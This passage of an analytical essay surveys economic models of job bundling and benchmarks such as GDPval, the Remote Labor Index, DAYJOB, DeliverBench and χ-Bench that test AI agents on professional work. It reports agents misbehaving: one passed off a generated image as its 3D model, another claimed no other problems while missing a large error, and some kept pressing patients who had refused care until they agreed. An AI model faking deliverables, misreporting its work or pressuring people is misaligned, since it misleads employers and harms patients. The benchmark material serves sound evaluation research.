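A more basic weakness is that GPT-5-mini put the tasks in order. A language model might group tasks on similar topics. If people also tend to use AI for similar topics, AI tasks would form runs even if nobody did them one after another. Demirer and colleagues tested the model on 345 shuffled process lists. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and reproduced 24% of the lists exactly. On records of eight real processes, including loan applications and hospital care, it ordered 79% of all pairs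 correctly but only 68% of neighbouring ones. Ten other prompts gave similar results.

These checks show that the model has some information about the order of tasks. They don't resolve the worry about topics, because they test whether a pair of tasks is in the right order, while the predictions depend on which tasks are next to each other. The run of 1.16 steps in the practitioners' catalogue is better evidence on that point, though the effect is small.

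Neither sample follows a piece of work from one step to the next. If one accountant asks Claude to reconcile figures and another, at a different firm, asks it to draft a memo, the data would count both tasks as AI work in the same occupation. The data don't record whether an AI system passed its own unchecked result to the next step. Someone may also keep using AI for the next task just because a chat window is already open. Demirer and colleagues describe their findings as associations rather than causal effects, and the findings are weak support for the model's mechanism.

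### Hand-offs and the boundaries of a job

Over a longer period, a firm can also change the boundaries of jobs by reassigning steps between workers. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm weighs the cost of unused skills against the cost of handing work from one worker to another.

A worker with many skills earns a higher wage, and the firm pays it even when she is using only one of them. The firm could save money by splitting her job among specialists, but then each specialist has to explain to the next what she did, why she did it and what remains uncertain. How much work this takes depends on where the job is split, since a half-finished analysis is harder to hand over than a signed-off specification.

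In the model, a job's cost is its total skill requirement multiplied by its total time, including any hand-off. In one example, three pieces of work require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours respectively. A hand-off takes 3 hours after the first piece and half an hour after the second.

| Division of the work | Cost if hand-offs are free | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 9 | 18.5 |
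| First two pieces in one job | 16 | 18 |
| Last two pieces in one job | 15 | 24 |
| Everything in one job | 30 | 30 |

If hand-offs cost nothing, the firm should split the work completely. With realistic hand-off costs, keeping the first two pieces together is cheapest, because the hand-off between them is expensive.

AI can make jobs broader or narrower. If it takes over the difficult part of a piece of work, the person who checks it may need less skill, so it costs less to give her other work as well. But her time during a hand-off also becomes cheaper, which favours splitting the work into separate jobs. If AI reduced the skill needed for the first piece from 3 to 1 and changed nothing else, three separate jobs would cost 10.5, compared with 11 for the current arrangement. AI might also write the hand-off notes. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which way jobs will change overall.

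A task list omits hand-offs because one person holds the whole job, which is the important point for premise C. While the data scientist both fetches and analyses the data, she doesn't need to write down her doubts about the invoice customers. If an agent takes over the fetching, someone has to communicate those doubts, and the old list didn't include that work. An agent could therefore do every task it was given and still leave the firm with more work than before.

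The same model suggests that a single AI system with broad abilities has an advantage. Firms divide work among people partly to avoid paying for skills that sit idle. An AI system that can handle contract law costs roughly the same to run whether it is working on a contract or a spreadsheet. If idle skills are nearly free but hand-offs are not, one system that can do every part of a job should be cheaper than a team of specialised agents.

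### Jobs that come apart and jobs that don't

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) observe in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks. The effect of AI on an occupation therefore depends on which tasks AI can do and how much it costs to separate them from the rest. If separating a task costs little, the job is a weak bundle, and a firm can give the task to AI and pay for it separately. If separating it is expensive, the job is a strong bundle, and AI is more useful as an assistant to the worker.

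A summary of a talk at Princeton lists three things that can keep tasks together in one job: a need to coordinate actions closely, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that can be measured only for the job as a whole. The data scientist's job has some of each. She may have to change the analysis during a meeting because the sales director has changed the question. She learns from fetching the data which figures to distrust when she presents them. And if the firm acts on her report and renewals keep falling, nobody may be able to tell whether the query, the analysis or the advice was at fault.

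Small tasks can also be hard to separate from the rest of a job. Autor and Thompson (2025) give the example of travel expenses in *Expertise*. Claiming them takes little skill, but professionals can't fully delegate it because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense.

Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists. According to Imas and his co-author, US regulators have since approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology. Yet the Princeton summary describes the specialty as among the best paid and hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases. The continued demand for radiologists fits the theory, but licensing rules and a growing need for scans could also explain it, so we can't tell from one profession how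 much the bundle itself matters.

Autor and Thompson have broader evidence from an earlier wave of automation. They compared tasks and wages in 303 US occupations over about four decades, assuming that workers in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, leaving accounting clerks mostly with problem-solving that required training and inventory clerks mostly with counting and stocking.

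| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The same pattern held across occupations, with pay rising and employment falling where automation removed the less expert tasks, and the reverse where it removed the expert ones. Autor and Thompson attribute this to how many people are qualified for the remaining work. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might also have fallen because each clerk could do more and firms needed only so much accounting. Either way, nobody could have predicted from a score for the automated tasks alone that the two occupations would move in opposite directions.

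Bundles can also change when no task is automated. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a theoretical paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that AI can lead firms to redraw jobs even if it only reduces the loss of context between people. In its model, machines with a standard interface tend to split jobs, while machines that need their operator's knowledge of the context can widen them. A strong bundle may protect a senior position and still eliminate the junior one whose task was automated.

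A strong bundle mainly hinders firms that try to remove tasks from a job one at a time or assign each task to a separate agent. A single system that takes over the whole job could in principle keep the bundle intact. To do so, it would have to remember what it learned while fetching the data and use it in the analysis, the presentation and the sales director's call two months later.

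## Tests of complete assignments

A firm that wants an agent to take over some of a data scientist's work needs to know whether the agent can turn a question into a finished report. Several tests now give agents whole assignments of this kind, and differ mainly in how much the agent has to find out on its own.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from the research group Epoch AI, compares three tests of complete assignments. GDPval, from OpenAI, has long, detailed briefs. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has clear requests but puts the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. The third, *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses real freelance projects with the files that came with them. Two newer tests leave more to the agent. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a request of a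 few lines and a folder of documents. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps releasing new material and client feedback during the project.

| Test | Average human time | What the agent gets | Grading rule | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | About 340 words of instructions, usually with one file or none | Experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's, or call a tie | 74% in February 2026 (at launch GPT-5 had 40.6%, behind Claude Opus 4.1) |
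| RLI | 29 hours | A client's brief and all the necessary files | Human judges find the work at least as good as the professional's | 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | A self-contained request and many irrelevant files | An AI judge checks the answer against a list of criteria | 30% in February 2026 |
| DAYJOB | 14 hours (healthcare), 17 hours (finance) | About 50 or 80 words and 20 to 26 files | An AI judge finds every criterion met | 24.7% (healthcare) and 23.9% (finance) in September 2026 |
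| DeliverBench | Weeks to months for the original projects | A brief, then new documents and feedback in stages | An AI judge gives the final package a mark out of 100 | 65.0 in November 2026 |

The last column contains different kinds of score. A GDPval percentage is the share of wins and ties against a professional, a DAYJOB percentage is the share of perfect attempts, and DeliverBench's 65 is an average mark.

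### Detailed briefs and premise A

For GDPval, professionals in 44 occupations wrote 30 tasks per occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards and then prepare a quote from a price list. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

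This comes close to what premise A requires, which is that people who do the work find the result as good as a colleague's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that, at launch, experts rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the professional's 40.6% of the time. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

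Both sides get credit for a tie, so with 14% ties, two equally good professionals would each score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that and won more than twice as often as it lost, so premise A looks true on average for these tasks. The experts still preferred the professional's work about a quarter of the time, and the win rate doesn't show whether the AI's version was slightly worse or unusable in those cases.

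GDPval's briefs also include some decisions that workers usually make themselves. Finley and colleagues count an average of 337 words per task across the 220 in the public set, three-quarters of which have at most one input file. They also note that GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem, both of which a data scientist usually has to decide. The results therefore support premise A only for tasks that somebody has already specified well.

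Some of the tasks are also out of date. More than half depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% require a forecast of something that has since happened, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent with web access can look up the answer instead of predicting it.

Newer models are hard to place on the same scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and reports Elo ratings, which rank models against one another. Its original version used an AI judge and no human work, so the ratings don't convert into a win rate against professionals. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means the judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it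 may have done less work on each task, although nobody has shown that this caused the drop.

### Freelance projects that somebody paid for

To find work with a real market price, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for $41 on average. They added some work from elsewhere, and 240 projects remained after several rounds of review. Each includes a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. They cover 3D modeling, architecture, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis. In one, a tree-care company wants a sixty-second animated advertisement set to a recorded voiceover.

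The professionals reported spending 28.9 hours on a project on average. A few very large projects raise that average, and half of all projects took 11.5 hours or less. The typical price was $200. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's search ranking.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human judges compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Three judges vote on each project, and RLI reports 94.4% agreement among them. That figure is weaker evidence of reliability when agents fail nearly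 every project, because two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would also agree about 95% of the time. Agreement on the successes matters more now that agents succeed on many projects.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had seen its work on only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. The corrected figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the full 240.

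By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The Center for AI Safety describes the trend as a doubling every three months. The endpoints fit that description, but the recent part of the trend depends on a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, so without Fable 5.2 the record would have risen by less than six points since July, much slower than that rate.

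### How much of the rise came from the scaffold

The test's scaffold changed a great deal while scores rose. At launch, agents had one hour per project, a budget of $30 and little of the software that professionals use. By July they had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where needed, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. They ran in their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which were extended to let them control the screen.

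The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that reviews each deliverable like a demanding client and sends it back for revision. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Brand and Burnham had suspected in February that the early scaffolds understated what models could do. For example, Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that the agents used. Agents working from a command line relied on a separate model to generate video, so that model's faults, such as garbled text, appeared in their work. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored under 4%, even though the testers had installed more software and extended the time limit before testing it.

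No one has published results for the same model in both the old and the new scaffold, so we can only set rough limits on how much the new scaffold contributed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% in the old scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new one. If Opus 4.8 was at least as capable as Opus 4.6, the new scaffold added no more than about four points for a model at that level. Fable 5 scored 15.8% in essentially the same scaffold as Opus 4.8, a gain of 7.5 points. By this estimate, the scaffold accounts for at most about a third of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%, and the better model accounts for the rest.

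The split isn't exact, because a strong model may gain more than a weak one from 24 hours and a critic. Fable 5's larger budget may also have helped it, even at its higher prices. The same uncertainty applies to the November jump from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, since any change in the scaffold between those two runs would explain part of it.

### Long projects that aren't harder

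The Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken the professional and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The curves must be noisy, since each model had only 15 to 38 successes, but they differ clearly from METR's, where success drops steadily as tasks take humans longer.

The difference probably comes from what people spend their time on. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and concluded that multimedia work involves many fiddly details. One of the longest projects, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours. An illustrator spends hours on a picture that an image model produces in seconds, while transcribing music may take a professional little time, but an agent still can't do it. Human hours are therefore a poor measure of how many dependent steps this kind of work has, and a 29-hour project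 on RLI shouldn't count as evidence of a 29-hour time horizon.

RLI does contain chains, in the form of parts that have to agree with one another. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failures at launch were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 14.8% were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape between two views. Some failures had more than one fault. Welingelichte Kringen's November report still lists projects with many interlocking files, such as building plans and 3D models of houses, among the hardest.

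### Judges that miss a faked picture

Three of the five tests in the table use an AI judge, and RLI's makers have tried one. They tuned it until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, matching the human judges' rate. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% for human judges. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did, but its pass rates for the newer ones were more than twice as high.

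One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the agent's 3D model, but the agent had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to discover this, and AI judges are bad at operating 3D software for the same reason that AI workers are.

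Tests that use AI judges mostly avoid pictures. APEX-Agents has an AI judge check facts against a list of criteria, and about 90% of its answers are text. A lawyer's task, for example, might be to decide whether a leaked set of records counts as personal data under European law. The task's folder contains the information needed, along with another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 30%, on tasks that take experts about two hours.

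That APEX-Agents score may be too low for two reasons. APEX-Agents used AI models to make its tasks harder, so the tasks may be less typical of the work than they look. The scaffold also supplied 79 tools, which the agent had to manage itself. Brand and Burnham note that many of these wrapped programming tools that models can already use, and they expect agents to do better with an ordinary coding scaffold.

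Agents' Last Exam, another set of professional tasks designed by experts, gives some idea of how much the choice of scaffold matters. In June 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in the Codex scaffold, 23.0% in Ale Claw and 21.1% in OpenClaw. These scores differ by only about three points, although all three scaffolds were modern. The average mark in Codex was 42.8%, well above the pass rate, so many of the failed attempts had done part of the work. On the hardest of the test's three levels, most combinations of model and scaffold passed no tasks.

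### Short requests and hidden problems

The requests in DAYJOB are closer to how colleagues ask for things. The shortest healthcare request is "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M", where "M&M" means a hospital's morbidity and mortality meeting. The agent has to work out from the files what its role is, what kind of document the meeting needs and which facts matter. It can't search the web or ask questions.

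Professionals wrote 50 healthcare and 80 finance tasks for the data company Surge AI. The task folders include irrelevant and outdated documents by design. In one, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25% in a later chat message, which appears as a screenshot. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, opens the delivered files, recalculates figures and checks each attempt against a list of criteria, typically about 48 for healthcare and about 58 for finance. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

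One finance task concerns a new client, the Caldervane Emerging Markets Fund. A colleague is about to send the fund its first reports and asks whether the reports should be held back because of anything in the thirteen attached files. The files include the firm's rules on which price source to use, price lists from several suppliers, reports from the accounting system and two e-mails.

Somebody had typed in the fund's ten share prices by hand. For Nerovexa, a South African company, the Bloomberg screen shows 261.200 with the currency code ZAr, meaning South African cents. The e-mail's table gives the code as ZAR, meaning rand, and the accounting system uses 261.200 rand. The position therefore appears a hundred times too large, at about $26 million instead of about $260,000.

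The folder also contains two prices that break the firm's rules on sources. A third price, for a Czech share, looks odd because the company has split its stock, but it is correct. An agent fails a criterion if it treats the Czech price as a reason to hold the reports.

GPT-5.6 Sol found both breaches of the rules, which together understated the fund by $132,000, and advised holding the reports. It missed the $25.7 million error and added, "No other release blocker was identified." A manager who trusted that memo would correct the two small problems and then send the reports with the large one still in them. The model could easily have divided by a hundred, but it failed to notice that the currency code needed checking. Models in AgentCoMa similarly skipped a judgement that they could make when asked for it directly.

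The request can also steer an agent away from the problem. In a healthcare task, a clinician wants the laboratory results checked before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless paralysis of the face. According to the notes, the patient has slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, which could be signs of a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol identified a possible vascular cause for neck pain with facial weakness, but then wrote in its reasoning, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and approved the discharge. A Grok model given the same record linked the symptoms to a possible torn artery and recommended keeping the patient for emergency tests.

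### What the 90% scores imply

Finley and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. GPT-6 Astra came second with 11.6% in healthcare and 21.5% in finance, and the medians were 0.6% and 2.5%. When an attempt needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 passed 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance.

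The arithmetic of $p^n$ can account for a low pass rate, but it incorrectly predicts how often the agent misses one criterion or a few. An agent that met each of 48 criteria independently with a probability of 97.1% would meet all of them 24.7% of the time, so a low pass rate is compatible with very good work.

| Criteria an attempt may miss | Healthcare, actual | Healthcare, if misses were independent | Finance, actual | Finance, if misses were independent |
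|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.7% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| One | 37.8% | 60% | 32.9% | 59% |
| Up to a tenth | 62.4% | 99% | 58.3% | over 99% |

(The predictions assume tasks of typical size, with 48 and 58 criteria.)

The criteria that Opus 5.5 misses come in clusters. Nearly two in five healthcare attempts, and slightly more finance attempts, meet less than 90% of the criteria, which means missing at least five or six in a task of typical size. If the failures came from scattered slips, almost every attempt would meet 90%.

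Some tasks are probably much harder than others, so misses would cluster even if those within each task were independent. The criteria also depend on one another. An agent that overlooks the Nerovexa price fails three criteria at once, for finding the error, stating its size and holding the reports until somebody corrects it. A task with 58 criteria may therefore have far fewer than 58 steps where the work can go wrong, each with larger consequences.

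The results for Opus 5.5 in healthcare fall into three groups. About a quarter of its attempts are perfect, 38% meet at least nine-tenths of the criteria but not all, and another 38% have more serious gaps. For the middle group, a person could often repair the work quickly if she knew where to look. But the 90% rule doesn't guarantee that the remaining faults are small, since all criteria count equally. Three misses in a list of 48 still leave a score of 94%, so a report with a mistake as serious as the Nerovexa one could pass easily. (The Nerovexa task itself has only 20 criteria, so the same three misses bring it down to 85%.)

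A real employer might accept work that fails the strict rule. Finley and colleagues give no score for professionals under the same rule, so we don't know how often a good fund accountant would satisfy all 58 criteria, or how far below that rate Opus 5.5's 24% is.

The agent's attempts cost $7.10 in healthcare and $11.47 in finance, very little compared with paying a professional for the roughly fourteen hours the work would take. A firm could afford to run the agent five times on every assignment, but someone would still have to find out which of the five memos, if any, was right.

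Mistakes in DAYJOB also spread through otherwise careful work. One agent, asked whether a furniture retailer should open new stores, built detailed forecasts for three sites and recommended borrowing to open one. It took the forecasts for five existing stores from the files, and these added customers' returns to sales instead of subtracting them. With the signs corrected, the loan would break the company's agreement with its lenders.

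### Projects in stages

DAYJOB ends when the agent delivers its files, whereas DeliverBench tests what happens when the agent has to build on files it has already delivered. Liu and colleagues worked with 13 experts to reconstruct eleven real projects, including an audit, a set of legal agreements, an interior design and an investigation into movements of money. They divided the projects into 150 subtasks, with between 6 and 21 per project. About two-thirds of the input files arrive after the project has started, and simulated clients comment on the agent's own submissions.

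In a project called Mars, the agent helps a digital infrastructure business replace its loans. The dependence between stages works as follows.

1. In the first four subtasks, the agent examines the company's finances, permits and insurance, the state of its equipment, and its taxes.
2. It turns the findings into a presentation for lenders and a paper for the investment committee, then revises the terms of the loan after a notice about interest rates and comments from lenders.
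3. It puts the revised terms into a financial model, then edits that same workbook to produce two scenarios for the committee.
4. It answers lenders' questions about its own documents and assembles six final files for signing.

Nobody replaces the agent's files with correct ones during the assignment. If the agent leaves an old interest rate in the financial model, both scenarios will use it. If it finds an unresolved problem with a permit in the second subtask, it has to include that problem in the papers for signing at the end.

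Claude Opus 5 had the best average mark for the final package, 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. The lowest of the other five systems averaged 40.4. Opus 5 got at least 90 marks on half of the subtasks. If a project needed all of its roughly fourteen subtasks to reach that level, and each had an independent 50% chance, fewer than one project in ten thousand would succeed. But a weak subtask usually spoils only part of the final package, so average marks are much higher than $p^n$ would suggest.

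All seven systems got lower marks for the final package than for their subtasks, by between 11 and 19 points on average. The final package got the lower mark in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that doing well on single tasks isn't enough to do well on a whole project.

The comparison has a weakness, because the final package is marked on some different criteria. The judge checks each file, whether the files agree with one another, and whether the whole package is ready for the client. The last two checks alone do not explain the fall in marks, because the marks for individual files were the lowest of the three. Across the seven systems, average marks ranged from 38.1 to 65.7 for individual files, from 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement between files, and from 56.1 to 74.3 for the whole package. The judge had already used many of the criteria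 for individual files on the subtasks, and applied them again to the final versions. At least some of the loss therefore seems to come from files that were adequate when the agent submitted them but wrong by the end, although the reused criteria may also be harder than average.

### Whether early errors carry forward

In two cases, the AI recorded a client's change in one place but left outdated information in another. In a financial investigation of a manufacturing group, the client corrected a planned payment from 48.415 million yuan to 42.492 million. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, recorded the new figure in its notes on the changes but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. In the interior design project, DeepSeek's agent recorded that the client no longer wanted a dressing table, but its list of current decisions still included keeping the table.

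The audit project gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Reviewers raised several issues with the agents' work, and all seven systems met the criteria for responding to them. Four passed the check for carrying the response through to the other files it affected, and only one passed the check for letting a reader trace it from file to file.

Agents can also repair their earlier work. In the investigation into movements of money, Opus 5 got zero on the second subtask because it hadn't submitted a required workbook of transactions. During the third subtask, it noticed that the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, from results it had kept. It finished with 84.1, the highest final mark of any system on that project. If one failed step ruined everything after it, the mark would have been much lower.

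So early errors do carry forward, and sometimes get fixed, but DeliverBench can't show how much they worsen the results. Measuring that would take the comparison needed for premise B, with a second run in which an expert supplied correct files for every subtask. Liu and colleagues didn't include one, and eleven projects is also a small sample.

An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, assigns the marks. It agreed with human experts on 93% of 478 decisions, but all those decisions concerned work by GPT-5.6 Sol on three projects. RLI's judge was also accurate on the agents its makers used to tune it, but inaccurate on new ones.

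### Epoch's objection

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job. Every assignment starts with one fixed set of instructions and ends with one set of files. The agent never has to find out what the client really wants, and it works without the policies, strategy and history of a particular company. Brand and Burnham expect progress on the tests to make AI more useful, but mainly by changing what people do. Workers would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

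The objection applies less to RLI than to GDPval, because freelance projects do arrive as a brief with some files. But RLI excludes projects that involved dealing with the client, which is a large part of freelancing. An automation rate of 41% on the remaining projects is therefore weak evidence of how many freelancers a client could do without.

DAYJOB and DeliverBench, which appeared after the review, partly answer the objection. DAYJOB's agents have to discover the real problem behind a request, and DeliverBench's clients change their minds. But reviewers at Surge AI made sure each folder contained everything needed to solve the task. In an office, the only person who knows a necessary fact may be a colleague on leave, and the worker has to realise that and wait. DeliverBench's designers also decided in advance when new documents would arrive and what information the simulated clients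 could have.

Brand and Burnham's two criticisms imply opposite errors. Self-contained assignments make agents look closer to replacing people than they are, while poor scaffolds make them look further away. The second criticism is somewhat weaker now that RLI runs models in their makers' own tools and gives them a day to finish, but better scaffolds don't address the first.

Epoch has since tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% on the list of requirements. One of Epoch's researchers had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed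 all of them.

An average of 65% doesn't show how many of the results Epoch could have used. If the requirements cluster as they do in DAYJOB, some of the work may have been nearly finished while the rest had to be redone from scratch. The tasks were real, but someone at Epoch chose them and handed them over one at a time.

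## Tests of holding a post over weeks and months

A person with a *post*, meaning a job that she holds over time, has to find and order much of her own work. A post differs from a series of assignments in five ways:

- It has no end date.
- Several pieces of work compete for her time, and she decides which comes first.
- She depends on colleagues and customers, who know things she doesn't and often want different things.
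- Her earlier decisions have consequences that she has to live with.
- People react to her work and expect her to learn from their reactions.

A freelancer who works for one client for a year is a borderline case. Suppose she writes 24 sales reports as formally separate assignments, each with its own brief, deadline and invoice. By autumn the brief may have shrunk to "same as last time, without Lisbon", which works only because she remembers last time. She also has to keep using the template she chose in January. On the other hand, the client decides what she does next, and nobody expects her to notice that renewals are falling.

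One way to tell whether she held a post is to imagine replacing her in October with an equally skilled stranger who gets all her files. If the reports stay just as good, the year was a series of assignments. If the client has to spend weeks explaining things and the first few reports are still wrong, she had something closer to a post. Most real arrangements would fall somewhere in between. The Remote Labor Index gives agents one freelance project at a time, so the agent is in effect a stranger on every project.

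### Colleagues in a simulated office

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software start-up. The company has internal websites for code, shared files, project plans and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the agent's colleagues, each of whom has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The 175 tasks come from software engineering, project management, finance, human resources and administration, and some require the agent to ask a colleague for information missing from the instructions.

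Each task has several checkpoints worth points. An agent completes the task only if it passes all of them, but a second score gives partial credit:

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times C,$$

where $C$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 for any other.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led early on, completing 24% of the tasks, according to Gilmurray's podcast episode *The Agent Company Benchmark*. Xu and colleagues later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3% and averaged 39.3% with partial credit. These last two figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so a typical failure was not a near miss.

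In October 2026, AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, a page that compares models by score and price, ranked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first, at 52.4%. That score may include partial credit, in which case the improvement is smaller than it looks. The model also dates from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the best current systems could do.

The agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, which most people would find easier. Some of their mistakes were social. One agent asked a colleague who to introduce itself to next, got a name, and then stopped without contacting her. Another couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, so it gave another user that person's name. Turing's *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents* reports a milder version of the first problem in a newer vendor test, where agents often worked out the right figure but never posted the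 required message or updated the project tracker.

Xu and colleagues warn against using their results to judge whether AI could take over a job, because they didn't cover all the tasks of any occupation. Another reason is that each task starts from a prepared state of the company, so an agent never has to deal with the results of what it did last week.

### A handbook and a queue of cases

*χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the paperwork of US healthcare. It has 25 cases for each of three kinds of work. In prior authorization, a hospital asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilization management, the insurer reviews such requests. In care management, a nurse contacts patients and plans their long-term support. The agent handles the cases in a simulator of 20 healthcare applications.

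The agent has to consult a handbook of 1,290 documents to find out what to do. The researchers developed the handbook with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine and describe it as an onboarding guide for a new hire. A single case can require several roles. For example, an insurer's agent may have to act first as the nurse who reviews a request and then as the medical director who decides it. The agent can't undo a step after submitting it.

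Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did best of 30 combinations of model and scaffold, resolving 28.0% of cases overall and 18.7% in all three of its attempts. People needed an average of 21 steps per case, so these aren't very long chains. Medical or procedural misjudgements caused the largest group of failures, 35%, and another 23% came from never taking a required final action.

The result most relevant to holding a post comes from a variant called Marathon. Two agents each got all 25 cases of one kind in a single session and could do them in any order.

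| Cases resolved | GPT-5.5, one at a time | GPT-5.5, all 25 together | Claude Opus 4.7, one at a time | Claude Opus 4.7, all 25 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 29.3% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Utilization management | 32.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Care management | 1.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 2.7% |

The average fell from about 23% to 3.8%. A shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain the drop. Opus 4.7 had a context of a million tokens and never had to summarise its work, while GPT-5.5 had to summarise up to six times in a session, yet they finished similar numbers of cases. In the runs that the researchers inspected, a typical agent started nearly all its cases, had 21 open at once, and finished very few. In prior authorization, neither agent submitted a single request, so the few cases they passed were presumably ones where submitting nothing was correct.

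An engineer could avoid most of this by starting a fresh session for each case, and the one-at-a-time columns show how much that would help. The scaffold would then be managing the queue, which is fine for an insurer with a steady stream of similar cases. It is less help to a data scientist who has three open questions of differing urgency and has to drop one because the sales director has called.

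A second variant connected a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent, and success on 23 prior authorization cases fell from 30.4% to zero. The drop is less severe than it looks because both sides now had to pass every check. Multiplying GPT-5.5's success rates on the two kinds of work gives an expected success rate of about 10%, or two of the 23 cases. Most cases stalled before the insurer's medical director made a decision.

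In 337 of 5,886 failed attempts, the agent kept rewording and expanding its offer of a care programme until a patient who had refused said yes. A count of finished cases would miss this kind of failure, though a nurse who did the same would eventually face a complaint.

χ-Bench has no human success rate for comparison, and its judge matters somewhat. When a different model judged the same work, Opus 4.6's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%.

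### A simulated year of selling snacks

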